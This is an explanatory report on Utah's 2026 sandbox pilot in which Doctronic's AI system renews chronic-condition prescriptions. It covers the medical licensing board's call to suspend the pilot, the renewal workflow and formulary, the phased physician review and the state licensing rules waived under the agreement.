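# The Utah medical board's call to halt Doctronic's AI prescription renewals

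## What is the dispute over Utah's AI prescription renewals?

In January 2026 Utah began letting an artificial intelligence system renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system belongs to Doctronic, a startup that runs a free medical chatbot. The pilot runs under a twelve-month agreement in which the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company. In April most members of the state's Medical Licensing Board, mostly physicians and physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused the next day.

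The medical board's members argue that every renewal requires clinical judgment, and they object that they learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. Officials respond that a physician still approves each renewal at the current stage, and that they can cancel the pilot if it proves unsafe.

### Renewals, refills and first prescriptions

A physician who diagnoses high blood pressure might choose lisinopril from among several drugs, set a dose, and write a prescription for 90 tablets with three refills. At each refill, the pharmacist hands over another 90 tablets, and nobody has to reconsider the treatment because the physician authorized those tablets in advance. Once the patient has used up the refills, or the prescription has expired, the pharmacist needs a new authorization, called a renewal, from someone with the power to prescribe. A renewal involves a decision to continue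 the same drug at the same dose.

Journalists, the board and Doctronic itself often write "refill" when they mean a renewal, which makes the pilot sound smaller than it is. A refill only carries out a decision that a doctor has already made, whereas Doctronic's system makes that decision anew. State officials explain in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances (drugs such as opioids, which the law restricts because people abuse them).

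The clinician who wrote the original prescription, or a colleague in the same practice, normally decides whether to renew it. In Utah that clinician need not be a physician. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, recent legislation has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. The proposal is part of the contract, which the state has published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

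Doctronic argues in the proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions "without any clinical interaction with the patient", or after asking a standard set of questions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in its letter to the state that "[e]ach refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Both statements can be true, because Doctronic is describing what busy practices do and the board is describing what a careful clinician ought to do. Much depends on which of the two an AI system has to match. In May, state officials compared the pilot with the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

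### The four parties

Doctronic has offered its chatbot, which is free and anonymous, since September 2023. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-chief executive, signed the agreement with Utah, and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, is a physician. At the time of the proposal, users could pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor from the company's network. In the pilot, the company's doctors review the AI system's decisions and take over the cases it escalates to them.

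Two offices in the Utah Department of Commerce are on the state's side. One is the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), which the Legislature created in 2024 and empowered to negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements. Each agreement relaxes specific state rules for one company's AI product for a limited time. Officials and reporters usually call this arrangement a regulatory sandbox. Zach Boyd directs OAIP.

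OAIP cannot grant this relief alone. The Utah Code defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as one between the company, the office and a relevant agency. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), directed by Mark Steinagel. DOPL issues professional licenses and "administers and enforces all licensing laws" for the state's occupations, according to a later contract with another company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). DOPL's signature matters most in practice because DOPL would otherwise take action against anyone prescribing without a license.

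Eleven of the Medical Licensing Board's fourteen members, eight physicians and three physician assistants, signed the April letter. They included the chair, Alan Smith, a family physician who also holds a pharmacist's credential. The board is not a party to the agreement, and the officials describe its role as advisory to DOPL and the Department of Commerce. The board used DOPL's letterhead to ask OAIP to suspend an agreement that DOPL had signed.

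According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. This board is separate from the Medical Licensing Board.

The Medical Licensing Board and OAIP have worked more closely since the spring. The board has set up a working group on AI, which OAIP says meets with it regularly to discuss proposals. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for a discussion with the board, OAIP asked members to help judge how the current pilots are performing and evaluate about 40 new proposals.

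### How the dispute unfolded

- 23–24 October 2025. Boyd and Pavelle signed the agreement on the 23rd, and DOPL's signature followed on the 24th. The published copy still has the word "draft" in its title.
- 6 January 2026. The state made the pilot public in a news release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and presented it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country.
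- March 2026. Boyd explained the pilot to the Medical Licensing Board at one of its meetings.
- 20 April 2026. Eleven board members asked for the program's immediate suspension "pending further discussion".
- 21 April 2026. Steinagel and Boyd replied that they would not suspend the pilot "at this time", and invited the board to review its data with them.
- 6 July 2026. The Associated Press reported the dispute nationally. Smith, speaking for himself, told the agency what he and his colleagues had in effect heard from the state: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."
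- 5 October 2026. Nolla Health, another startup, began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Boyd told the broadcaster that members of the medical board had taken part in developing it. Two more companies, August AI (renewals) and Expect Fitness (pelvic floor therapy), had joined the state's list but had not yet started, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) noted three days later.

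### Two common misreadings

The board's own letter contains a mistake about dates. In it the members wrote that Utah and Doctronic "entered into an agreement" on 6 January 2026. That was the day of the news release. The parties had signed more than ten weeks earlier, so the board had gone uninformed for longer than its letter implies. The correct date also fixes the end of the pilot's first term, which ran for twelve months from the signing and so expired in October 2026, not in January 2027. (The letter has suffered from a similar slip. The Associated Press placed it in March, the month of Boyd's appearance before the board, but the letter bears the date 20 April.)

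The other misreading is that no physician takes part. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* suggest this, although the article itself mentioned that doctors were reviewing every renewal. The headline describes what the agreement eventually permits. In Phase One, the first of three stages, a physician licensed in Utah approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians would check every renewal afterwards in Phase Two, and only a sample in Phase Three. Even then, a licensed physician's name would stay on each prescription.

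The pilot was still in Phase One in the summer. Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, online in August 2026, that doctors were still involved "but the AI is still doing all the work". The company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

There is no sign that the pilot has moved to Phase Two, and OAIP's FAQ did not mention a move as of 24 October 2026. The FAQ does describe a change that makes Phase Two harder to reach. The pilot could previously advance after processing 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 of its own, and OAIP must still approve the step. The FAQ also doesn't mention an extension. OAIP describes any continuation past October 2026 as a new decision, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued beyond its first year.

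### The case for the pilot

Doctronic first points to a shortage of doctors. According to the company's proposal, which relies on a 2024 article in *The Salt Lake Tribune*, 24 of Utah's 29 counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. Rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents, and some counties have none. A patient there whose prescription has run out may wait weeks for an appointment or drive a long way to one. Patients often learn that a prescription has run out only at the pharmacy counter. The pharmacist then has to get a new authorization from the prescriber's office, which delays that patient and the others in line. The physician also has to spend time on the paperwork, which Doctronic counts among the causes of burnout.

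National figures also support this, though less directly. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036 (Medical Economics, 2026). The same article cites survey data from Doctronic's blog that put the average wait for a new patient appointment at about 26 days in major US cities, and more than 45 days in some markets. But people who need a renewal have already had a prescriber, so waits for new patients mainly affect those who have since moved or lost their doctor.

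The other half of the case is adherence, meaning whether patients take their medicines as prescribed. In the state's news release, Oskowitz put the avoidable medical costs of non-adherence at "over $100 billion" a year. Doctronic's proposal gives a range of $100 billion to $300 billion in direct health care costs, citing a 2017 report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), on Doctronic's website, repeats the lower figure and adds that failing to get a renewal in time is among the most common reasons for missed doses. The state announced that renewals account for "roughly 80% of all medication activity" but did not define medication activity or give a source.

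The cost estimates show that non-adherence is expensive, but none of them separates out lapsed prescriptions, so they do not show how much of the expense an AI renewal system could remove. Patients also miss doses because they forget, cannot afford the medicine, or feel ill when they take it, and faster renewals do not help most of these patients.

People outside the company also think the problem is real. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, accepts that patients may face provider shortages and cost barriers when renewing prescriptions, and describes the pilot as a response to both. Boyd gave Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) two reasons for authorizing it: renewals are interesting as a public health problem and as a way to use the health care workforce efficiently. Doctronic hopes to do much more than renew prescriptions.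 Its proposal calls renewals "an ideal starting point", and Oskowitz told the Associated Press of a future in which the system also orders tests and analyzes the results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients.

Phase One can test little of this. Patients may avoid a visit, but a physician still has to review every case, so the pilot cannot yet show that it frees physicians for other work. About three months after the launch, officials acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that they had no robust evidence of benefits. They had anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock availability and help in several languages, and had left most outcome measures for later phases.

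## How does Doctronic renew a prescription, and when does a physician review it?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached Doctronic's proposal to the contract as Schedule B, so the company must run the pilot as the proposal describes. Schedule B describes the renewal process from the patient's first login to the pharmacy counter. It also sets how many of the system's decisions a physician must check, and whether that happens before or after the patient gets the medicine.

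### From login to pharmacy

A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old woman in rural Utah, has taken 10 mg of lisinopril every morning for two years to control her blood pressure. She has used her last refill and needs a renewal.

The patient first opens a free account, because the pilot does not allow anonymous use as Doctronic's ordinary chatbot does. The website checks her location because, according to Doctronic, both she and her pharmacy must be in Utah. Before the system discusses her prescription, the company must tell her that she is using generative AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to OAIP. She must acknowledge all this before continuing.

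An outside firm, likely CLEAR or ID.me according to Schedule B, then verifies her identity to a federal standard for online identity checks. The check typically compares a government-issued ID and a selfie with existing records, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). It is partly meant to stop a person from using several accounts to collect the same medicine more than once.

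Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing information, and compares the name on the label with the identity she has just proved. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, the system displays a message that it cannot help her, with an email address for technical support. Schedule B does not include a referral to a physician at this point.

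It is unclear whether the process still includes the photograph. Doctronic's website does not list it as a step, and Medical Economics described a system that retrieves the patient's existing prescriptions and highlights the ones that qualify. The company may have replaced the photograph with a records search, or it may only have shortened its description of the process.

The system then queries Surescripts, the national prescribing network, for anything newer than the prescription she has shown. Suppose her doctor raised the dose to 20 mg in the spring, but she photographed the old 10 mg bottle. Surescripts should return the newer prescription, and Schedule B then requires the system to escalate the case to a provider licensed in Utah. But if her doctor instead told her over the phone to take two of her old tablets, Surescripts would have no new prescription to return, and the system could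 learn of the change only from her.

It gets that chance during the medical questioning, which has eight parts. Schedule B gives a heading and a short description for each part but no questions for particular drugs. The questions for a patient taking lisinopril might be as follows.

1. *Medication.* The system confirms the name, dose, frequency and route: lisinopril, 10 mg, once a day, by mouth. If she answers that she now takes two tablets, her answer conflicts with the label.
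2. *Indication.* She takes the drug for high blood pressure. Other patients take lisinopril for heart failure, which calls for different follow-up questions.
3. *Efficacy.* The system asks whether the drug is working. She may have readings from a cuff at home, but the system cannot measure her blood pressure itself.
4. *Safety.* This part covers new side effects. Lisinopril quite often causes a dry cough, and in rare cases a dangerous swelling of the face and throat.
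5. *Interactions.* She lists everything else she takes, supplements included. Potassium tablets or daily ibuprofen would matter here.
6. *Clinical status.* The system asks about new illnesses and about whether she has had the laboratory tests that her treatment calls for. With lisinopril, doctors usually check kidney function and potassium.
7. *Allergies.* She reports any new ones.
8. *Symptoms.* Dizziness on standing up could mean that her blood pressure has dropped too low.

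The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal is appropriate. It also uses First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid the drug. If she mentions a cough that has lasted since the winter, a doctor might well switch her to a different drug. Doctronic's system is not allowed to change her treatment, so it can only renew the lisinopril or escalate the case. Medical Economics reported that it must escalate when a patient describes concerning symptoms.

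Schedule B is clearer about dose changes than about symptoms. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose, her renewal has to go to a physician, because Schedule B gives that example. For symptoms, it refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not publish them. A cough should stop the renewal, but nobody outside the company and the state can look up whether it does.

If nothing prevents the renewal, the system sends it to the pharmacy the patient has chosen. In Phase One, a physician must approve it first. The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated. Pavelle said in January that the whole process "almost always takes less than 30 minutes" (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, *Fortune*).

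Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors about a renewal, Pavelle said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). The company does report the renewal to Surescripts, so a doctor whose record system connects to that network can find it there.

### What the system may renew

Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. The system may renew a medicine a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician licensed in Utah, in person or by telehealth. Schedule B leaves that limit to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug, and the Utah Department of Commerce promised the medical board only that these visits would take place "at regular intervals". A patient who always gets 90 days needs about four renewals a year, so the limit determines whether she must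 see a clinician within the year. The wording does not rule out a video call with one of Doctronic's own doctors.

The formulary is Schedule C of the agreement. It lists 192 drugs and combinations, sorted into nine groups.

| Group in the formulary | Number of drugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | ibuprofen, albuterol, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | lisinopril, amlodipine, atorvastatin |
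| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, folic acid |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | latanoprost |
| Men's health | 7 | finasteride, tamsulosin |
| Anticoagulants and antiplatelets | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel |

Doctronic's clinicians drew up the list of drugs eligible for renewal. Several doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah then reviewed it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) and recommended removing some drugs they considered riskier. Doctronic removed them before the launch, according to a May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP). OAIP later removed butalbital and flecainide, which would leave 190 drugs.

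The memorandum excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Only the ban on controlled substances appears in the text of Schedule B. The other three exclusions depend on which drugs the formulary lists. The formulary omits warfarin and lithium, which need regular blood tests, but it includes levothyroxine, metformin and lisinopril, for which doctors also order periodic blood tests. "Routine monitoring" must therefore mean something narrower here than it would in most clinics.

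Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic "took all injectables off" as a precaution, including some diabetes drugs it hopes to add later. Yet Schedule C lists medroxyprogesterone for contraception, and American doctors give it by injection for that purpose. The list does not specify dosage forms, so the system may renew only the tablets, which have other uses.

The formulary leaves out opioids but includes other pain medicines, although Medical Economics and Nolan both wrote in January that it left out pain medicines. Its largest group is inflammation and pain, with ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib among the 50 entries. State officials describe the pilot as one for chronic conditions, but the formulary also includes some drugs for short-term problems, such as a cough and cold syrup, loperamide for diarrhea, and phenazopyridine, which people usually take for a couple of days to relieve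 the pain of a urinary infection. Such drugs seldom need renewing. The formulary also includes anticoagulants, for which a mistaken renewal could cause serious bleeding. OAIP's memorandum proposed extra screening for several of them, as well as for steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

### How a case reaches a physician

In the later phases, the system may send a renewal without prior approval, but a case can still reach a physician in three ways.

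The system escalates some cases automatically. Schedule B requires this when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the system also escalates cases when there are signs that a patient is not getting proper follow-up care.

The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that she does not have to give a reason. She might ask because she finds the questions confusing or would rather discuss her cough with a person.

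The pharmacist can also escalate a renewal, and Doctronic has to provide a direct line for this. A pharmacist who knows the patient might see the AI label and check the renewal more carefully, since no doctor has read it. But the pharmacist works from pharmacy records and would not necessarily know about a symptom the patient mentioned only to the chatbot.

In all three cases, the physician works with Doctronic. The doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril, and who may know why the patient takes 10 mg rather than 20 mg, has no set role in the process.

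Schedule B adds automatic monitoring. A language model reviews every conversation for quality and safety (a technique called "LLM as a judge"), and other software looks for dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is deteriorating. The company must also log each decision so that reviewers can trace it. The automatic checks may catch errors that physicians would not have time to look for, but Doctronic is using its own software to check its own system, and Schedule B gives no error rate for these checks.

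### What the patient pays

In January a renewal cost $4. Doctronic told Medical Economics that the fee covered identity verification and the retrieval of medical records. This appears to conflict with Schedule B, in which Doctronic promised that patients would pay nothing to open an account or verify their identity and that the company "shall pay any and all fees". By 23 July, Doctronic described renewals on its website as "currently free". The patient or her insurer pays for the medicine itself.

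It is less clear what patients pay when the system escalates their case. In January, patients whom the system did not clear could have a free video visit. In July, the website listed video visits at $39 or an insurance copay and did not mention an exception for escalated cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises a free telehealth consultation to patients "in any active pilot" in its FAQ, but in a passage about newer pilots. A charge would discourage people from using one of the pilot's safeguards.

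### The three phases

The original agreement ties each phase to a number of patients.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, concordance, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus escalations by patients and by pharmacists |
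| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In Phases One and Two, the reviewing physician considers whether the renewal was appropriate and whether the system took an accurate history, screened properly for interactions, and reasoned soundly about symptoms. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that if the physician and the system disagree, reviewers look at the case again and rate the risk with a published academic scoring method.

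Suppose the system overlooks the cough of the woman on lisinopril. In Phase One, the physician can refuse the renewal before she receives any tablets. In Phase Two, the physician reviews the renewal after the prescription goes out, so the woman may already have a 90-day supply at home, and someone has to contact her. State officials told the board that this review would come "soon after" the prescription, but Schedule B sets no deadline.

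In Phase Three, most likely no physician would read her case. If the system issued 1,000 renewals in a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them, plus any that someone had escalated. A random sample of that size can reveal common types of error but is much less likely to catch rare ones, and a missed warning sign in a patient on a blood thinner would probably be rare. Schedule B also provides for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and clinical outcomes, although the agreement lasts only twelve months unless the state extends it.

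Doctronic must report on the benchmarks in each phase, but the published agreement sets no passing score for any of them. For example, it defines concordance as agreement between the AI system and the reviewing physician without specifying the rate required. The state's letter to the board requires the system to demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase One before Phase Two begins, but it gives no threshold either.

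The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a clinical tool ordinarily "has to meet a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that the public can read the agreed benchmarks in each contract. Doctronic's contract, the first of its kind, has no such rate. Officials may have agreed on one privately, and they still have to approve the move to Phase Two, but the public cannot check their decision against an unpublished rate.

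The approval rate is an odd benchmark because it measures how many eligible requests the system approves without modification, so a system that approved everything would score 100%. A high rate would help Doctronic's case that the system saves physicians time, but it isn't evidence of safety. OAIP says its agreements give a company nothing to gain by escalating less, but without a pass mark, it is impossible to tell whether a cautious system with a low approval rate would be held back.

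### From 250 in total to 250 in each group

OAIP later fixed a real flaw in the threshold by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before it can leave Phase One. Under the original rule, patients taking drugs such as lisinopril, amlodipine and atorvastatin, which are among the most widely prescribed in the country, could have supplied most of the first 250 cases. The system might then have begun renewing apixaban, an anticoagulant, without prior review, even if physicians had never checked any of its apixaban renewals.

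The change also slows the pilot. OAIP does not define "medication group", but if it means the nine groups in the formulary, the full list needs at least 2,250 prescriptions to leave Phase One, nine times the old total. Cardiovascular drugs would probably leave early, while the eye drugs and the five anticoagulants and antiplatelets could take much longer. The delay is useful for the anticoagulants because physicians would keep checking some of the riskiest renewals before they are sent. For a time, a patient who takes both apixaban and lisinopril might have the apixaban renewal reviewed before it is sent and the lisinopril renewal reviewed afterwards.

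Counting by group still leaves individual drugs with few reviewed cases. The cardiovascular group contains 42 entries, so 250 prescriptions spread evenly would give about six for each. The actual spread will be uneven, and a rarely used drug such as hydralazine could enter Phase Two with one reviewed case or none. OAIP also has not explained whether the 1,000-patient figure for Phase Two now applies to each group or to the whole pilot.

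The unit of counting has also changed, from patients in Schedule B to prescriptions in the FAQ, which uses prescriptions for both the new rule and the old one. Someone who renews three medicines is one patient but three prescriptions, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost at once for a second or third. It therefore takes fewer people to reach 250 prescriptions than 250 patients.

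It is also unclear when the change took effect, as the FAQ does not date it. On 8 January, two days after the state announced the pilot, Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions "in each drug class", and Nolan described the same rule. In April a spokesperson for the Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) that Phase One covered the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class". Between those dates, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* followed the contract and put the threshold at 250 patients. Most likely, Doctronic and the state counted by class from the start and later amended the contract to match. If so, the amendment slowed the pilot less than its wording suggests.

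Accounts of Phase Two also conflict. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase. Oskowitz had similarly told Nolan in January that, after the first 250 renewals in a category, the company would randomly sample 10% of later interactions. Under the contract, however, physicians review all 1,000 Phase Two patients, whereas under a 10% sample they would review about 100.

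The contract is the better guide, because the state's April letter also describes a Phase Two in which clinicians review prescriptions after the system issues them, with random sampling only in Phase Three, and the FAQ's list of changes to the contract does not include a switch to sampling. The company's executives may have conflated the last two phases when they spoke to reporters. Doctronic's website conflates all three. As of 23 July, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance, but the company told patients on its website that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal".

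## Which laws did Utah set aside for the pilot, and which still apply?

Utah law forbids practicing medicine without a license, and an AI system has no license. OAIP and DOPL did not change that law, but DOPL promised not to enforce parts of it against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its proposal. That promise does not stop a patient from suing, and it does not bind the federal government, which has its own rules on who may prescribe and on medical software.

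### The law behind the agreement

Utah's 2024 *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (S.B. 149) created OAIP and a "learning laboratory", in which the office studies AI products and advises lawmakers on regulating them. Each mitigation agreement serves the same purpose by giving the state evidence on whether it still needs a rule. The National Law Review lists two agreements before Doctronic's, one with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and one with Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions.

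Any company that uses or wants to use AI in Utah may apply. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that it can monitor and limit the risks, and that the test's size and length suit those risks. The product must also offer "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". Because the law requires only potential benefits, Doctronic could start without proving that its system helps patients.

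The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), H.B. 320, changed the program on 6 May 2026, more than six months after Doctronic signed its agreement. It also renumbered the statute, so the section numbers cited in the agreement are out of date.

| Subject | Section when Doctronic signed | Section since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, legal effect and termination of agreements | 13-72-302 | 13-72-401 |
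| Eligibility | 13-72-303 | 13-72-402 |
| Participation in the learning laboratory | 13-72-304 | Repealed |
| Length and extensions | 13-72-305 | 13-72-403 |

Every agreement must limit how the company may use its product, list the safeguards, and specify the regulatory relief granted. H.B. 320 added to this list the disclosures companies must make to consumers and the reporting needed for audits, and it required OAIP to audit participants regularly. But it also deleted a sentence requiring OAIP to work with participants "to establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". That sentence was still in force when Doctronic signed its agreement, which included benchmarks but set no passing scores for them.

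A first agreement can last up to 12 months. To extend it by another 12 months, the company must ask at least 30 days before it ends, and OAIP must decide before it expires. Doctronic's deadline to ask fell in late September 2026. The 2024 law allowed one extension and the amended law allows two, but Doctronic's contract still provides for only one.

The program is temporary. S.B. 149 originally had a repeal date of 1 May 2025, according to *Utah SB 149, Chapter 70 (Artificial Intelligence Policy Act)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Lawmakers later moved the date to 1 July 2027, as Werner (2024) noted this February in an update to *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework*. A full-year extension for Doctronic would run to October 2027, past the repeal date of the law that authorizes it. If the law lapses, the contract lets OAIP demand amendments,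 and the contract terminates if the parties cannot agree on any.

Either OAIP or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The termination clause does not mention DOPL, the agency that the medical board advises, so DOPL apparently cannot end the pilot by itself. If Doctronic breaches its obligations, OAIP can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic does not provide an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and DOPL can pursue its usual penalties.

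H.B. 320 also clarified how far this relief can go. The 2024 law defined regulatory mitigation as terms on restitution, time to correct a violation before penalties, reduced fines, and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. Only the last of these could cover permission to do something the licensing law forbids, and even that is an awkward fit. H.B. 320's definition expressly covers an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" it.

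OAIP's power in October 2025 probably went beyond softening penalties. Even the 2024 text kept companies subject to all requirements "not expressly waived or modified" by their agreements, which implies that an agreement could waive some. A critic could still argue that OAIP had no power to waive the licensing law.

### Schedule A, clause by clause

Schedule A of the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the regulatory relief for the pilot. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes this relief as exceptions to state rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

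The first clause allows Doctronic, for twelve months, to use its AI system to authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription and send it to a pharmacist licensed in the state. The clause does not mention a physician.

In the second clause, DOPL agrees to take no action over "unlawful conduct", which in Utah's licensing code includes practicing a licensed profession without a license. This protection covers only the renewals described in the company's proposal, and only while Doctronic follows the agreement. If the system raised a patient's lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg, DOPL could treat that as unlicensed practice.

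The third clause relaxes the state's telehealth law, *Scope of telehealth practice* (Utah Legislature, 2023). A later part of Schedule A explains how each duty applies to the AI system.

| Duty of a telehealth provider | Treatment of Doctronic's system |
|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient and disclose license and credentials | Met if the system follows the workflow in the proposal |
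| Take a clinical history, then establish a diagnosis and look for contraindications before prescribing | Met if the system follows the workflow in the proposal |
| Without an established relationship, do not prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or a history the patient supplies | Met if the system follows the workflow in the proposal |
| Know the medical resources near the patient and refer when necessary | Met if the system follows the escalation rules |
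| Keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Does not apply |
| Hold an active license in good standing | Does not apply |

The rule against prescribing from a questionnaire would have been the hardest for Doctronic to satisfy. Patients, usually new to the service, answer questions online. Although the system also checks Surescripts, most of its information about their current health comes from those answers. The duty to take a history is easier to meet, because a human clinician may also get the history "from the patient or another provider", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

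The exemption on medical records is harder to explain. It frees Doctronic from the telehealth law's requirement to give patients a record, even though the company already logs every decision. Patients may still have a right to a record under federal privacy law, which the agreement does not change.

The fourth clause protects clinicians. DOPL will not discipline someone who works for Doctronic "solely by being the named prescriber" on a renewal, as long as that person does not interact directly with a patient or another provider. The protection extends to the conduct rules for nurses, psychologists, physicians, physician assistants and several other professions. (Two of the citations, including the one for physicians, point to Utah's tax code. The links behind them lead to the right statutes, so these are typing errors.)

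In Phase One a physician reads and approves each renewal, which is more than lending a name, so the clause probably does not protect a physician who approves a bad one. In Phase Three a physician's name could appear on hundreds of renewals that she has never read, and DOPL could not discipline her for them. If she phoned a patient to ask about a cough, she would have interacted directly and might lose the protection for that case. This gives a careful doctor a reason not to call, though the drafters presumably wanted ordinary standards to apply once a doctor starts treating someone.

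DOPL has agreed not to enforce the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians against a doctor who merely lends her name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its public FAQ that these standards "are untouched", which is true only in the narrow sense that they remain on the books.

The last clause excludes everything else on Doctronic's website, including its ordinary chatbot and video visits. Schedule A also requires any human clinician who deals directly with a Utah patient to hold the proper license, and bars the system from renewing drugs outside the formulary.

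### What the agreement leaves in force

Doctronic is still subject to every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive. Injured patients, local governments and the state, except for DOPL, keep all their legal remedies. Under that wording, DOPL's promise does not bind a county prosecutor, although the permission in Schedule A would make a prosecution for unlicensed practice hard to win.

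Suppose a patient on apixaban, an anticoagulant, tells the system that her stools have turned black, which can mean internal bleeding. If the system renews the drug anyway and she ends up in the hospital, she can sue for malpractice. DOPL might also be free to act, because its promise depends on Doctronic following the proposal, which requires the system to escalate possible complications.

It is less clear whom she could hold responsible. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is uncertain whether the company behind the AI is equally responsible. Courts have not settled the question, she said, mainly because nobody has brought it to them yet. The doctor in Phase Three might deny making any decision, and the company might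 respond that a licensed doctor was the prescriber.

OAIP requires companies in the program to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Doctronic told Marketplace that it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. The statute frees the state from responsibility for claims arising from a pilot, and Doctronic has to hold both offices harmless.

The agreement also leaves privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws in place and adds some duties. Doctronic must protect patients' data to the standard that Utah sets for government bodies. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, even after removing names. It must also obtain any permits that federal agencies require, including clearance for its software if needed.

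### Doctronic's terms of service

Doctronic's terms of service could have taken away many of the legal rights that the agreement left to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its May memorandum to a section in which the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same section, the company denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, rejected liability for harm from delayed care, and limited damages on any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since Doctronic has charged patients little or nothing for renewals, the limit was in practice $200.

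Officials reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes any medical practice to malpractice claims. They proposed that the company delete the malpractice disclaimer without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and lift the damages cap for renewal decisions. They also wanted changes to three related clauses. The numbering in an intermediate version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* suggests that one of these forbade users to rely on the service without prompt review by a physician, a rule that patients in Phase Two would have broken by taking their renewed medication.

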